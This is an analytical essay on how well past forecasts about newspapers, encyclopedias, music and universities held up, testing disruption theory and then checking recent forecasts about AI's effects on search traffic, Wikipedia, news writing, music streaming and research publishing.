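Forecasters were worst at predicting when something would end. Seven of the twenty predicted that a product or many institutions would disappear or become insignificant by a certain date, and all seven dates were too early. An organisation that loses income can usually cut staff, products and buildings for years before it closes.

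Encyclopedias are the main exception. Britannica's print sales more than halved in four years, sooner than Kister had expected electronic encyclopedias to catch up, and Microsoft closed Encarta. Microsoft earned nearly all its money elsewhere and had little reason to keep a small, declining product, whereas a newspaper company with nothing else to sell has a strong reason to keep going. For-profit colleges also closed quickly once regulators tightened the rules.

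This pattern looks stronger than it is because only the early dates have arrived. By 2017, Dawson already thought many of his later dates were too distant.

### Steady trends and sudden changes

Under Fine's assumptions, the gentle decline in print and the growth online cancel out until 2022, so in effect she forecast no change in total advertising for sixteen years. A more pessimistic analyst who used the 5% yearly fall in print that Potts saw in 2007 would have forecast about $20 billion for print in 2022, four times what it actually earned. So a range of forecasts based on the rates of the time would still have missed the outcome.

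Fast trends, such as the newspaper losses of 2009 and Wikipedia's early doubling, also misled forecasters. The common error was to treat a recent rate as permanent, whether it was slow or fast.

Trends can still help forecasters. In Mullins's study, forecasters who extended numerical trends did better than those who used other methods, and Albright's panel found that forecasts succeeded most often in computing, where costs fell steadily. Shane Richmond of the *Telegraph* forecast a sudden fall instead of extending a trend, but he didn't say how large it would be.

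### Products and income

Stoll found screens unpleasant compared with newspapers. Esposito thought *Britannica* was too good to be competing with Encarta. Crichton thought the news was too shoddy to survive. All three judged the product, but the damage came from losing the income that supported it, such as newspapers' classified advertising or the $1,500 that parents would pay for a set of *Britannica*.

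The same mistake can make a forecast too gloomy. Negroponte compared paper with digital files, and Thrun's supporters compared classroom lectures with online ones, without asking whether publishers and universities would lose their income.

Fine is an exception to the pattern. She understood why the classifieds were leaving but still underestimated the fall. Jupiter's and Forrester's music analysts also studied revenue, and they nearly always overestimated the total. Asking about income helps a forecaster find the weak point in a business but not predict how quickly the business will fail there.

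### Missing winners and mixed motives

Only six of the twenty forecasts named a winner, and those by Fidler, Crichton, Forrester (in 2000) and Winer were wrong. Newspaper executives who feared for their classifieds in the 1990s also named cable companies and Microsoft, and overlooked Craig Newmark. Clemson's notes suggest that this is because people in big companies tend to miss radically new uses of a technology, and outsiders find them.

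Goldman Sachs and the *Times* named the right winners, but both wrote when the winners were already apparent. Spotify was already the leading streaming service in 2016, and the *Times* was forecasting its own sales. James Brancheau of Gartner is a better exception because he picked Google in 2004, although he also picked Starbucks.

A forecaster's motives are a good reason to check a forecast, but they don't reliably show which way it will be wrong. Some forecasters wanted to alarm people, as Dawson later admitted of his earliest dates, and some publishers wanted to calm investors. But Goldman Sachs's early music forecasts were too pessimistic, although its business interests should have made it optimistic. Henderson had a reason to be accurate, with $100 at stake, and he lost. Forrester sold advice on digital change, yet its figures for the whole music market were too optimistic.

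In *Great expectations*, the technology journalist Herb Brody (1993) argued that most predictions about technology turn out to be wrong and that many companies lose money as a result. He looked for patterns among companies that had predicted wrongly, found that they had done so for a variety of reasons, and thought that knowing the pitfalls gave a forecaster a major advantage. The weakness of his method is that a collection of failures cannot show whether accurate forecasters extrapolated trends and had things to sell just as often.

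Another pitfall is to ignore how much the old technology will improve. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* gives the example of gallium arsenide, which enthusiasts expected to replace silicon in computer chips. Silicon kept getting cheaper, and gallium arsenide found its market in mobile phones instead. This pattern hardly appears among newspapers or encyclopedias. Print newspapers survived longer than forecast mostly by getting smaller, and few people would say that they got better.

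### Disruption theory

Forecasting errors cannot explain the failure of companies whose managers saw the threat coming. According to Greenstein, Britannica's managers understood the CD-ROM, and Tony Ridder worried about electronic classifieds ten years before print classifieds collapsed. Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation is the best-known attempt to explain why good managers in this position still fail.

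*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) traces the theory to Christensen's study of computer disk drive makers. The leading firms did well with *sustaining* innovations, which improve a product in ways its existing customers value. They did badly with *disruptive* ones, which are worse by the usual measures but cheaper, smaller or more convenient.

In Christensen's theory, established firms improve their products faster than customers' needs grow, so they offer many customers more than they can use, which he calls *overshoot*. An entrant then sells something simpler to the least profitable customers, or to people who had bought nothing before. The incumbent's managers could copy it, but they put their money into projects with higher margins and larger markets. As the entrant's product improves, it attracts better customers, and the incumbent retreats to the most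 profitable ones until few of them remain. Each step makes sense for a manager trying to increase profit.

Whether an innovation is disruptive depends on the firm. The internet helped catalogue retailers, which could use it to do what they already did, but it hurt shops, which could not.

Encarta fits much of this account, since it was cheap and simple, and Britannica earned far more from a printed set than it could from a disc. Online classifieds fit less well. Newspapers had no profit to gain from free listings, as the theory predicts, but according to Fine these listings were also better than printed notices because buyers could search them. There is also little sign that newspapers had been offering people selling used cars more than they needed.

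### Seventy-seven cases

Christensen argued that the theory of disruptive innovation could be tested only against many historical cases. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh (2015) tested it against the 77 examples in two of his books, the second written with Michael Raynor. They surveyed and interviewed about 80 experts on the industries concerned. The questions included whether firms had been improving before the innovation arrived, whether they were improving faster than most customers could absorb, and whether the leaders lost significant market share afterwards. When experts on a case disagreed, the researchers decided in the theory's favor.

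| Element of the theory | Cases that had it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvement overshot customers' needs | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

If the four elements were independent, four or five of the 77 cases would have all four by chance (0.69 × 0.22 × 0.61 × 0.62 × 77 ≈ 4.4). Seven cases did, which is not much more. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, notes that airlines and surgeons had not overshot what customers wanted, and that postal services lacked the means to respond to email. Even for the seven cases that fit, he prefers other explanations, such as the old commitments that burdened American steel companies.

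The economist Joshua Gans thought the test too strict. In *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (Digitopoly, 2015), he proposed using only the 53 cases in which incumbents were improving, because the theory is about well-run firms. He would also drop overshoot, which he called a side-show, and count only devastating blows as failures. Dropping overshoot could change the result a lot, since only 17 cases had it. Based on the published totals, between 7 and 47 cases could fit without it, compared with about 20 expected by chance. His stricter definition of failure would then remove some of those cases.

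Baatartogtokh replied in the comments that the theory loses much of its logic without overshoot, because overshoot creates the entrant's opportunity. He also pointed out that Christensen and Raynor had picked the 77 cases themselves, which should have favoured the theory.

In *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, a set of replies to the study, business school professor Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. He is right about the number of experts, because one expert's opinion decided many of the cases. But his first objection weakens the theory, because each added requirement can only reduce the number of cases that fit.

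A theory can be useful for prediction even when it describes the past badly, and Christensen and colleagues cite some evidence that disruption theory is. Christensen's predictions about six industries, published in 2004, turned out right in four. If each had an even chance, though, guessing would do at least as well about a third of the time. Raynor used the theory to predict which of 48 new ventures at the chip maker Intel would survive, without knowing the results, and did significantly better than chance. Business students also got better at this task after learning the basics of the theory. But survival is a crude measure, and predicting it for a new venture inside one company is a much smaller task than forecasting the future of an industry.

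Christensen's best-known failed prediction was that the iPhone would not succeed. King reports that Christensen later called the iPhone disruptive, but to personal computers rather than phones.

### Seeing the threat and spending on it

Clark Gilbert, then a professor at Harvard Business School, and Christensen spent two and a half years studying the newspaper industry's response to the internet. According to Nieman Reports, their work included a field study of 18 companies, a survey of the 100 largest metropolitan papers and 71 interviews.

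Gilbert distinguished two kinds of inertia: *resource rigidity*, where a firm won't move money into the new technology, and *routine rigidity*, where it spends the money but keeps working in the old way. He concluded that a perceived threat makes managers release money but also cling harder to their routines. A publisher might therefore pay generously for a website and then run it like a printed newspaper. One newspaper in his case studies set up a separate venture from the start and kept its lead in the move from print to digital.

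This explains more of the newspaper record than the idea that publishers did not see the threat, but later researchers only partly confirmed it. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarises a study of German booksellers and European mobile telephone companies, in which managers also released money when they expected a gain, provided that they felt in control. Fear of a loss led them to do so only when they felt moderately in control.

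Gilbert tried out his own advice as head of the *Deseret News* in Utah. A little more than three years after he took over, the newspaper and its digital company earned 45% of their revenue from digital sources, against an industry average of 17%, according to the American Press Institute. That share doesn't show how much the digital business earned, and it also rises when print revenue falls.

Separate digital units did not save every newspaper company. According to *The Innovator's Dilemma*, a chapter of the Shorenstein Center's Riptide oral history, Knight-Ridder and the Tribune Company both created such units early, and both companies failed. They were partners in CareerBuilder, a successful jobs site. In 2000 Tribune spent $8 billion on Times Mirror, another newspaper group, and the deal disrupted much of Tribune's digital work. *Inertia and Incentives*, by the management scholars Kaplan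 and Henderson, also describes the general record of such units as mixed.

Christensen told the Riptide interviewers that accountants keep pulling new units back into the main company because it always looks cheaper to use existing resources than to build new ones. Tony Ridder described the same pressure among his publishers. He told them to build the best internet business they could, even at the expense of print, and they replied that he was also pressing them for profits, which came from print.

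### When it pays to decline

Ridder's publishers may have been right to protect print. In 1995 the *Mercury News* had revenue of about $250 million. At a 20% profit margin, which was ordinary for newspapers then, its profit would have been $50 million a year. Mercury Center's web revenue was $120,000 a month, or about $1.4 million a year, before costs. Newspaper advertising did not peak for another ten years, so an owner who protected print could have made roughly $500 million in profit over that decade.

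Management scholars have long treated this as a legitimate strategy. Harrigan's *Strategy Formulation in Declining Industries* (1980) lists five options for a firm in a shrinking market: leave early, milk the business for cash, shrink selectively, hold its position, or invest more. In a later book, *Managing Maturing Businesses*, she argues that the right choice can bring high returns even in industries that look hopeless.

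King thinks Christensen neglected the possibility that a new market may be worth little even to the company that wins it, and he advises managers to calculate its value first. Kodak became the largest seller of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market, and still went bankrupt. Its rival Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemicals to make coatings for flat screens and other products, and prospered. A newspaper that had won the online market for small ads by making them free would have earned very little from them.

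Maximizing short-term profit damages a business in ways that its accounts may not show for a while. Nieman Reports' *Newspapers Arrive at Economic Crossroads* describes how newspapers in the 1990s raised advertising rates and dropped readers whom advertisers did not want, and argues that this made their decline worse. Thomson, a Canadian group, chose to protect its margins and eventually sold its American papers when it could not raise their margins above 17%, according to Nieman Reports. The strategy can suit owners who want to leave the business, but it does not suit the remaining readers and journalists.

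Evans and Wurster used the inaction of Britannica's executives to infer what they believed, but an owner who saw the decline coming and preferred to take the profits would look the same from outside as one who had not noticed the danger. Forecasters who attributed a publisher's slow response to complacency may therefore have misunderstood why it was slow.

### Few cases, one cause and hindsight

Sixteen of the twenty forecasts got the direction right, but this is weaker evidence of skill than it appears because many of the forecasts overlap. If they were independent and each had an even chance of being right, sixteen or more would be right only about 0.6% of the time. Six of them, by Crichton, Nielsen, Fine, Crosbie, McIntyre and Dawson, concern the decline of printed newspapers. Counting those six as one leaves eleven right out of fifteen, and luck would produce a result at least that good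 about 6% of the time. The remaining forecasts also overlap, so the real probability is higher than 6%.

Another objection is that the internet caused nearly all the damage, and another technology might behave differently, as radio and television did. King and Baatartogtokh's 77 cases partly answer this, because they include steel, meat and surgery as well as internet cases such as email and online bookselling. In 29 of the 77, the incumbents did not flounder, although Christensen and Raynor had chosen the cases as examples of disruption, which suggests that people are too ready to see established firms as falling.

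Hindsight is harder to deal with, because anyone who knows the outcomes can find a pattern in them. A different set of twenty forecasts might have suggested a different list. In an essay quoted by e-Literate, the historian Jill Lepore made the same complaint about Christensen's theory, which she said rested on "a set of handpicked case studies".

A partial safeguard is to test patterns from older cases on newer ones. A forecaster using the record of newspapers, music and encyclopedias up to 2010 would have correctly expected printed books and universities to outlast the dates set for their end, and the damage to depend on whether a rival could take their income. The same forecaster would also have expected outsiders to take most of the money, but so far publishers and degree-granting universities have kept it.

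This test isn't free of hindsight either, because anyone choosing the patterns today already knows what happened to books and universities. Caplan and Henderson avoided this problem in 2011 by agreeing on a number, a date and a government table before either could know the outcome.

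## Forecasts about AI, search, news and music that can now be checked

Some forecasts about AI in these industries can now be checked because their target dates have arrived. The most widely repeated one is about search engines, which still send publishers and Wikipedia a large share of their readers. Others are about who would write the news and how much income musicians would lose.

### Gartner's 25%

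In February 2024 Gartner (2024) forecast that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026, because people would put their questions to AI chatbots instead. Gartner gave a number and a rough date, but no starting year, region or way of counting searches. It also told companies to rethink their marketing, a subject on which it sells advice.

Trade journalists soon treated Gartner's forecast about the number of searches as a forecast about traffic from search engines, as in Search Engine Land's *Will traffic from search engines fall 25% by 2026?* Searches can rise while traffic falls, because people can search more and still click on fewer results.

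Datos, a company that analyses browsing records, tested the forecast against its data for 2023. *Predicted 25% Drop In Search Volume Remains Unclear* reports that Google's share of visits to four sites (Google, Bing, Yahoo and OpenAI) fell only from 91.5% to 90.7% that year. OpenAI's share reached 3.1% in the spring and then settled between 1.1% and 1.4%. The typical visitor tried the chatbot a few times and lost interest, so Datos concluded that 2026 was far too soon for a 25% fall in search volume. Datos was right to doubt the forecast, but one of its main reasons was weak. Chatbot use in 2023 was a poor guide to later use, as Viewtron had been for electronic news, and by the autumn of 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users.

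### Popular phrases and total searches

A July 2026 study by Fractl, a marketing agency, seemed to confirm Gartner's forecast. It compared search volumes in April 2026 with those a year earlier for about a million phrases, each typed into search engines at least 10,000 times a month. Fractl reported a 29% decline in search volume across these phrases, and PPC Land (2026) repeated the figure.

The search phrases drew 35.4 billion searches a month in total. Those that had lost more than 15% of their volume accounted for 10.29 billion, or 29%. That 29% is their share of searches, not the fall in total search volume.

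Fractl also reported that total demand was flat, but this is no better supported. Phrases that had gained more than 15% accounted for 10.31 billion searches, and Fractl's net change of 16.8 million appears to be the difference between that figure and the 10.29 billion for declining phrases. Calculating the real change requires knowing how much each group gained or lost. The declining phrases lost an average of 41%. If 10.29 billion is their volume after that loss, they had lost about 7.2 billion searches a month, and the growing phrases would have had to more than triple to make up for it. If it is their volume before the loss, the growing phrases needed to gain only about 41%. The total could therefore have risen or fallen.

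By contrast, in March 2025 the audience research company SparkToro used Datos's panel of computer users to estimate that Google searches had grown by more than 20% during 2024. The two studies cover different years, and SparkToro estimated all searches while Fractl followed a fixed list of popular phrases.

People ask longer questions when AI answers them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in October 2026 that queries in AI Mode, a version of Google search that works like a chatbot, were about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. If 100 people used to search for "running shoes", and now 60 do while another 50 each type a long question of their own, the popular phrase has lost 40% of its volume but total searches have grown by 10%. Fractl's list would miss most of the long questions, because few would reach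 10,000 searches a month.

### What Google and OpenAI report

Google does not publish regular counts of its searches, but it compares them with earlier periods. It told investors that queries grew in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and said they were at an all-time high in its *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, queries grew faster than at any time in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google has an incentive to present its figures favorably, but inventing growth would expose it to lawsuits. Clicks on its advertisements also rose by 8% that quarter (Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

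Google is earning less from the extra use. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, reports that Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. An executive partly blamed the slowdown on AI Mode, which brings in less advertising money per query. Even 12% growth is very far from what most readers of Gartner's forecast would have expected.

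A figure from OpenAI seems more favorable to Gartner's forecast. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, put ChatGPT's search-like queries at roughly a fifth of Google's. Fry counted only requests for which ChatGPT searches the web, according to *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). But ChatGPT often searches without the user asking, and Fry gave no figure for Google. Ehsan cites two lower estimates from search marketing firms, 12% from Ahrefs and 7.5% from seoClarity.

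Gartner may have meant that Google would have 25% fewer searches than it would have had without chatbots, and these figures allow a rough test of that more generous reading. If ChatGPT handles one search for every five on Google, and all of them would otherwise have gone to Google, Google has lost one in six searches, or about 17%. The lower estimates imply losses of 11% and 7%. ChatGPT would need a third of Google's volume for the loss to reach 25%. Other chatbots would add to the loss, but some questions put to ChatGPT probably did not replace a search.

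The best evidence on whether ChatGPT replaces search engines comes from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), a study of 45,386 American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. It compared households that had started using ChatGPT with those that started later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly after a household adopted ChatGPT, then fell to about 39% below their earlier average after 20 to 30 weeks. If every adopter cut back this much, adopters would have to account for about 64% of all searches (0.25 ÷ 0.39) to produce a 25% fall overall. At most about 7.9% of active households in the full panel visited ChatGPT in any one month.

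That share must have grown a lot since, and a desktop panel misses phones. But the 39% may overstate the effect, because households chose when to start and might have done so when they were searching unusually often. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied what happened after 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Existing users then used ChatGPT more, but their conventional searches did not detectably change overall. Searches fell by 36% among households that had searched little before.

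### Fewer clicks

*AI summaries* were a bigger threat to publishers than a fall in searches. A model writes these answers, and the search engine shows them above its links. Google brought them to all American users in May 2024 as AI Overviews.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) is a Pew Research Center study of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. The panel made 68,879 different searches, and about 18% of all searches produced an AI summary. The table shows how visits to each kind of results page ended, as a share of visits to that kind of page.

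| What the user did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Stopped browsing | 26% | 16% |

The difference does not prove that summaries discourage clicking, because they appear more often for long queries and questions, whose answers may need no click anyway. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and for each person's habits. However, they identified which searches produced a summary by repeating them in April, so some pages may have looked different in March. A two-week field experiment with about 1,000 people provides better evidence of cause. In that experiment, AI summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary links. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) describe it in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, alongside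 their own work on Wikipedia.

Even if summaries caused the whole difference, websites would have lost only about 8% of their clicks from Google in March 2025, with 18% of searches affected and the click rate in those searches falling from 15% to 8%. The loss grows as Google shows more summaries, and researchers disagree about how common they are. Digiday's *Measuring Google’s AI Overviews’ impact* cites an estimate from the search data firm Semrush that only 11.4% of searches produced one that month, though this was almost double the share six months earlier.

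Publishers expect much larger losses. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, surveyed 280 media leaders for its January 2026 report. On average they expected visits from search engines to fall by 43% over three years, and about a fifth expected to lose more than three quarters. The institute also published figures from the analytics firm Chartbeat showing that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 sites had already fallen by a third in the year to November 2025.

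Another two years at that rate would leave publishers with 70% fewer visits than in late 2024. The media leaders expected a further 43% fall over three years from a lower starting point, so they must have thought the decline would slow. That seems sensible, because people who extrapolated from newspapers' losses in 2009 were badly wrong.

Small sites have done worse. Outlets with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their search visits in two years, according to Chartbeat data from March 2026 reported by PPC Land. ChatGPT replaced few of those visits, supplying under 1% of publishers' page views. Shi and colleagues help explain why: a visit to another website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, against 31.1% of Google searches. A session can contain many questions, so the gap per question is even wider.

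None of the Chartbeat figures separates the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes to Google's ranking or readers turning to video. The newspaper closures of 2026 therefore can't simply be blamed on AI, even though Editor and Publisher's *Local news losses accelerate as digital traffic plunges, Medill warns* (2026) reports that local publishers' online audiences shrank dramatically in the same period.

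The verdict on Gartner's forecast depends on which resolution criterion one chooses.

| What could have fallen by 25% | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All searches on Google, including AI Mode | Fastest growth in five years, late 2026 | Wrong, even about direction |
| Searches for a fixed list of popular phrases | Phrases with 29% of the volume declined, others grew | Not shown |
| Searches Google would have had without ChatGPT | 7% to 17% lost, if every ChatGPT search replaced one | Right direction, too large |
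| Google searches answered only with links | 11% to 18% had a summary in March 2025 | Open without a count for 2026 |
| Visits from Google to publishers | Down by a third in the year to November 2025 | Right, but not what Gartner forecast |

The fairest measure is the number of searches, since Gartner wrote about search volume and predicted that chatbots would replace queries. By that measure, the forecast was wrong. If AI Mode did not count as "traditional" search, Google could make the forecast come true by redesigning its own pages, without losing a single user to a chatbot.

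Another Gartner forecast does concern traffic. According to Search Engine Land, Gartner expects visits from unpaid search results to fall by 50% or more by 2028, based partly on a survey of 299 consumers in August 2023. The small sites in Chartbeat's data have already lost more than that. As with the 25% forecast, whether this one proves accurate will depend largely on whose traffic Gartner meant.

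### Wikipedia and the disguised bots

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that people had viewed 8% fewer Wikipedia pages from March to August than in the same months of 2024. In May it had noticed an unusual rise in traffic that seemed to come from Brazil, and found that much of it came from bots built to look like human readers, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). After the foundation improved its bot detection and recounted, it found that human readership, which had appeared steady, was falling.

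Bots generate enough page views to hide a change of that size. Wikimedia engineers attributed 35% of page views to bots in a presentation, and Seets, Lieb and Smith counted more than 88 billion automated views in 2025. However, the foundation corrected its figures only from April 2025, so if disguised bots were already inflating the 2024 figures, the true fall was smaller than 8%.

The foundation blamed AI summaries and the move of younger readers to video. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan isolated the effect of the summaries by comparing the same articles in different languages. Google introduced AI summaries by default in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if summaries reduced visits, search traffic to the English articles should have fallen more than traffic to the German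 and French versions.

It did. The table compares average monthly search visits per article before the change (December 2023 to April 2024) and after it (May to December 2024).

| Edition | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

All the editions lost visits, so summaries can't account for the whole 15.7% fall in visits to the English articles. Those articles kept 84.3% of their visits, about 5.5% fewer than the 89.2% they would have kept had they followed the German ones. The comparison with French, on a slightly larger set of articles, gives a loss of 4.8%. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of search referrals as the measure.

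The 5% estimate probably understates the effect on readers who saw summaries, because most English-language readers live outside the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. The method also assumes that English-language readership would otherwise have changed as German and French readership did. If Americans took up ChatGPT faster that year, chatbots caused some of the 5%.

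Search supplies roughly 70% to 80% of Wikipedia's visits, so a 5% loss of search visits would cut the total by about 4%. That is half of the 8% decline reported a year later, by which time Google had brought summaries to more than 100 countries. Neither decline is close to a collapse. Computing describes a worry that fewer readers will lead to fewer donors and volunteers. Eric Goldman's failed forecast of 2005 followed similar reasoning, and the number of active editors on English Wikipedia has so far held up.

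### Who writes the news

Kristian Hammond was a computer scientist at Northwestern University and a co-founder of Narrative Science, whose software turned data such as baseball scores into short articles. Around 2011, he forecast that a computer program would win a Pulitzer Prize, the leading American award for journalism, within five years. He also forecast that computers would write more than 90% of news within fifteen years.

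No computer program had won a Pulitzer by 2016. Two of the teams that won in 2024 used machine learning to search through evidence, but people wrote the stories.

Hammond's 90% forecast comes due about now. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran detection software on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online that summer, and estimated that AI had written about 9% of them, wholly or in part. The software makes mistakes, and it can't detect when a reporter uses a chatbot to plan an article. But the share would have had to grow tenfold in little more than a year for Hammond to be right.

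Outside newspapers, his forecast looks better. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new English-language articles on the web. The share had stopped rising by then, and Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's results. So AI probably writes a much larger share of the articles published than of the articles people read.

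Hammond expected computers to cover events that no reporter would, such as children's baseball games, not to replace the remaining reporters. If reporters wrote 100 stories and software added a report on each of 900 children's matches, software would write 90% of the news, but almost nobody outside the players' families would notice. A forecast of the share of articles written by software is therefore little help in predicting journalists' jobs or readers' habits. Hammond was selling the software, so he had no reason to choose a less striking measure.

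He also wrongly expected the prize-winning program to come from his own company, Narrative Science, whose software needed tables of data to work from. The articles that detectors now flag presumably come mostly from general chatbots, which can write on most subjects.

### Half the uploads, few of the streams

Music shows the same gap between what AI produces and what people choose. In October 2026 the French streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025 up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, which usually means someone used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. If that proportion still held, real listeners playing AI-generated tracks would account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

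CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, had published a much larger forecast in December 2024. The study, by the consultancy PMP Strategy, estimated that AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028, a total loss of €10 billion over five years. It forecast that AI-generated music would supply about 20% of streaming services' revenue by 2028.

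AI music's share would have to grow about sevenfold in two years to rise from Deezer's highest figure to 20%. Digital music sales grew more than a hundredfold between 2002 and 2007, so fast growth is possible. Deezer also labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so their share may be higher on other services. Streaming is only part of CISAC's forecast. The study forecast more damage in music libraries, which sell background music for films, advertisements and shops. Their customers have much less reason than fans to care who played the music. Deezer's figures don't cover these libraries.

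| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Cause | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2024: search volume falls 25% by 2026 | Wrong for Google's total | Too large | Not yet | Partly right: chatbots replaced some searches | Partly right: chatbots grew, but so did Google |
| Hammond, about 2011: a program wins a Pulitzer by 2016 | Wrong | No figure | Too early | None given | Wrong |
| Hammond, about 2011: computers write 90% of news by 2026 | Right | About ten times too large for newspapers in 2025 | Too early | Partly right: cheap text, but from chatbots | Wrong |
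| Media leaders, 2026: search visits fall 43% in three years | Right so far | Open | Open until 2029 | Partly right: summaries reduce clicks | None named |
| CISAC, 2024: 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028 | Open | Far too large so far for streaming | Open | Open | Open |

CISAC's forecast of income "at risk" will be hard to check even in 2028, because it is measured against what creators would have earned without AI. If their royalties rise every year until then, CISAC could still argue that they should have risen more. Its forecast that AI music will supply a fifth of streaming revenue will be easier to check if the streaming services publish the figure.

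## How far the earlier record applies to AI and knowledge institutions

Universities, libraries, academic journals and encyclopedias bundle several services, as newspapers did, and AI can already provide some of what each offers. But their users often don't pay for them. Taxpayers, universities and donors cover much of the cost, and they may respond to a cheap substitute differently from the people who bought classified ads in newspapers.

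### What each institution does, and who pays

| Institution | What it does | Who mostly pays | What AI could take over first |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Teaches, awards degrees, does research, gives students a social life | Students, families, governments, research funders | Explaining, tutoring and marking |
| Library | Stores and lends, helps people find things, offers a place to work | Taxpayers, or the university it belongs to | Finding sources and answering questions |
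| Journal | Checks papers, certifies them, distributes and keeps them | University libraries through subscriptions, or authors' funders through fees | Drafting papers and screening them |
| Encyclopedia | Summarises, checks and organises knowledge | Donors for Wikipedia, schools and libraries for *Britannica* | Answering quick questions |

Universities depend largely on awarding degrees, which is why mass online courses did them little harm. A chatbot can teach better than a recorded lecture because it answers questions and can explain a point in another way, but it can't award a degree that employers trust. It could still make degrees less valuable indirectly. If students can get a chatbot to write their essays, employers will learn less from a good grade, and universities will have to spend more on supervised exams.

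Journals have already survived losing control over the distribution of papers. arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before peer review, has distributed research since 1991. Physicists and mathematicians still send the same papers to journals, because universities hire and promote people partly on where they publish. An AI that reviewed papers well would threaten the journals' remaining role of vetting research, but only if hiring committees accepted its judgments.

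Libraries answer questions for free, so AI can't take income from them directly. But if people take their questions to a chatbot instead, visits fall, and a council may cut the budget that also pays for the shelves and the reading room.

Encyclopedias look the most exposed to AI. Many readers want only a quick answer, which an AI summary can give them without their visiting the site, and Wikipedia's donors and new editors come from those readers.

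### What forecasters expect

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, the public and *superforecasters*, who are people with unusually accurate records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The project's launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over several years.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). It defined AGI as AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If that happens, the median expert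 expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Because these dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

This definition covers lecturers, librarians and journal editors, so the forecast is a rough guide to when AI could do their work. It is not a guide to whether students, councils or hiring committees would accept the result. The institute's summary of the survey contains no forecast for universities, libraries or journals.

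The panel also raised its estimate of AI's importance. On a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. On average, experts now give AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040 and another 35% chance of going higher. Among panelists who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One revision is weak evidence, but repeated revisions in the same direction would be a warning, as they were when Merrill Lynch kept cutting its newspaper forecasts.

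The panel seems to have been too cautious about the near future. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

Forecasts about particular institutions come mostly from individuals, and few include a number. Furze (2025) argues in *GenAI is Normal Edtech* that a technology might be ready in a year or two while a school system needs 10 to 20 years to work out how to use it. Forecasts that give dates for American college closures are based mainly on a shortage of students, not on AI.

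### More papers than people can check

The clearest early evidence comes from arXiv. Its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and by 40% a year over the last two. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, or about 22 for every 100 submissions.

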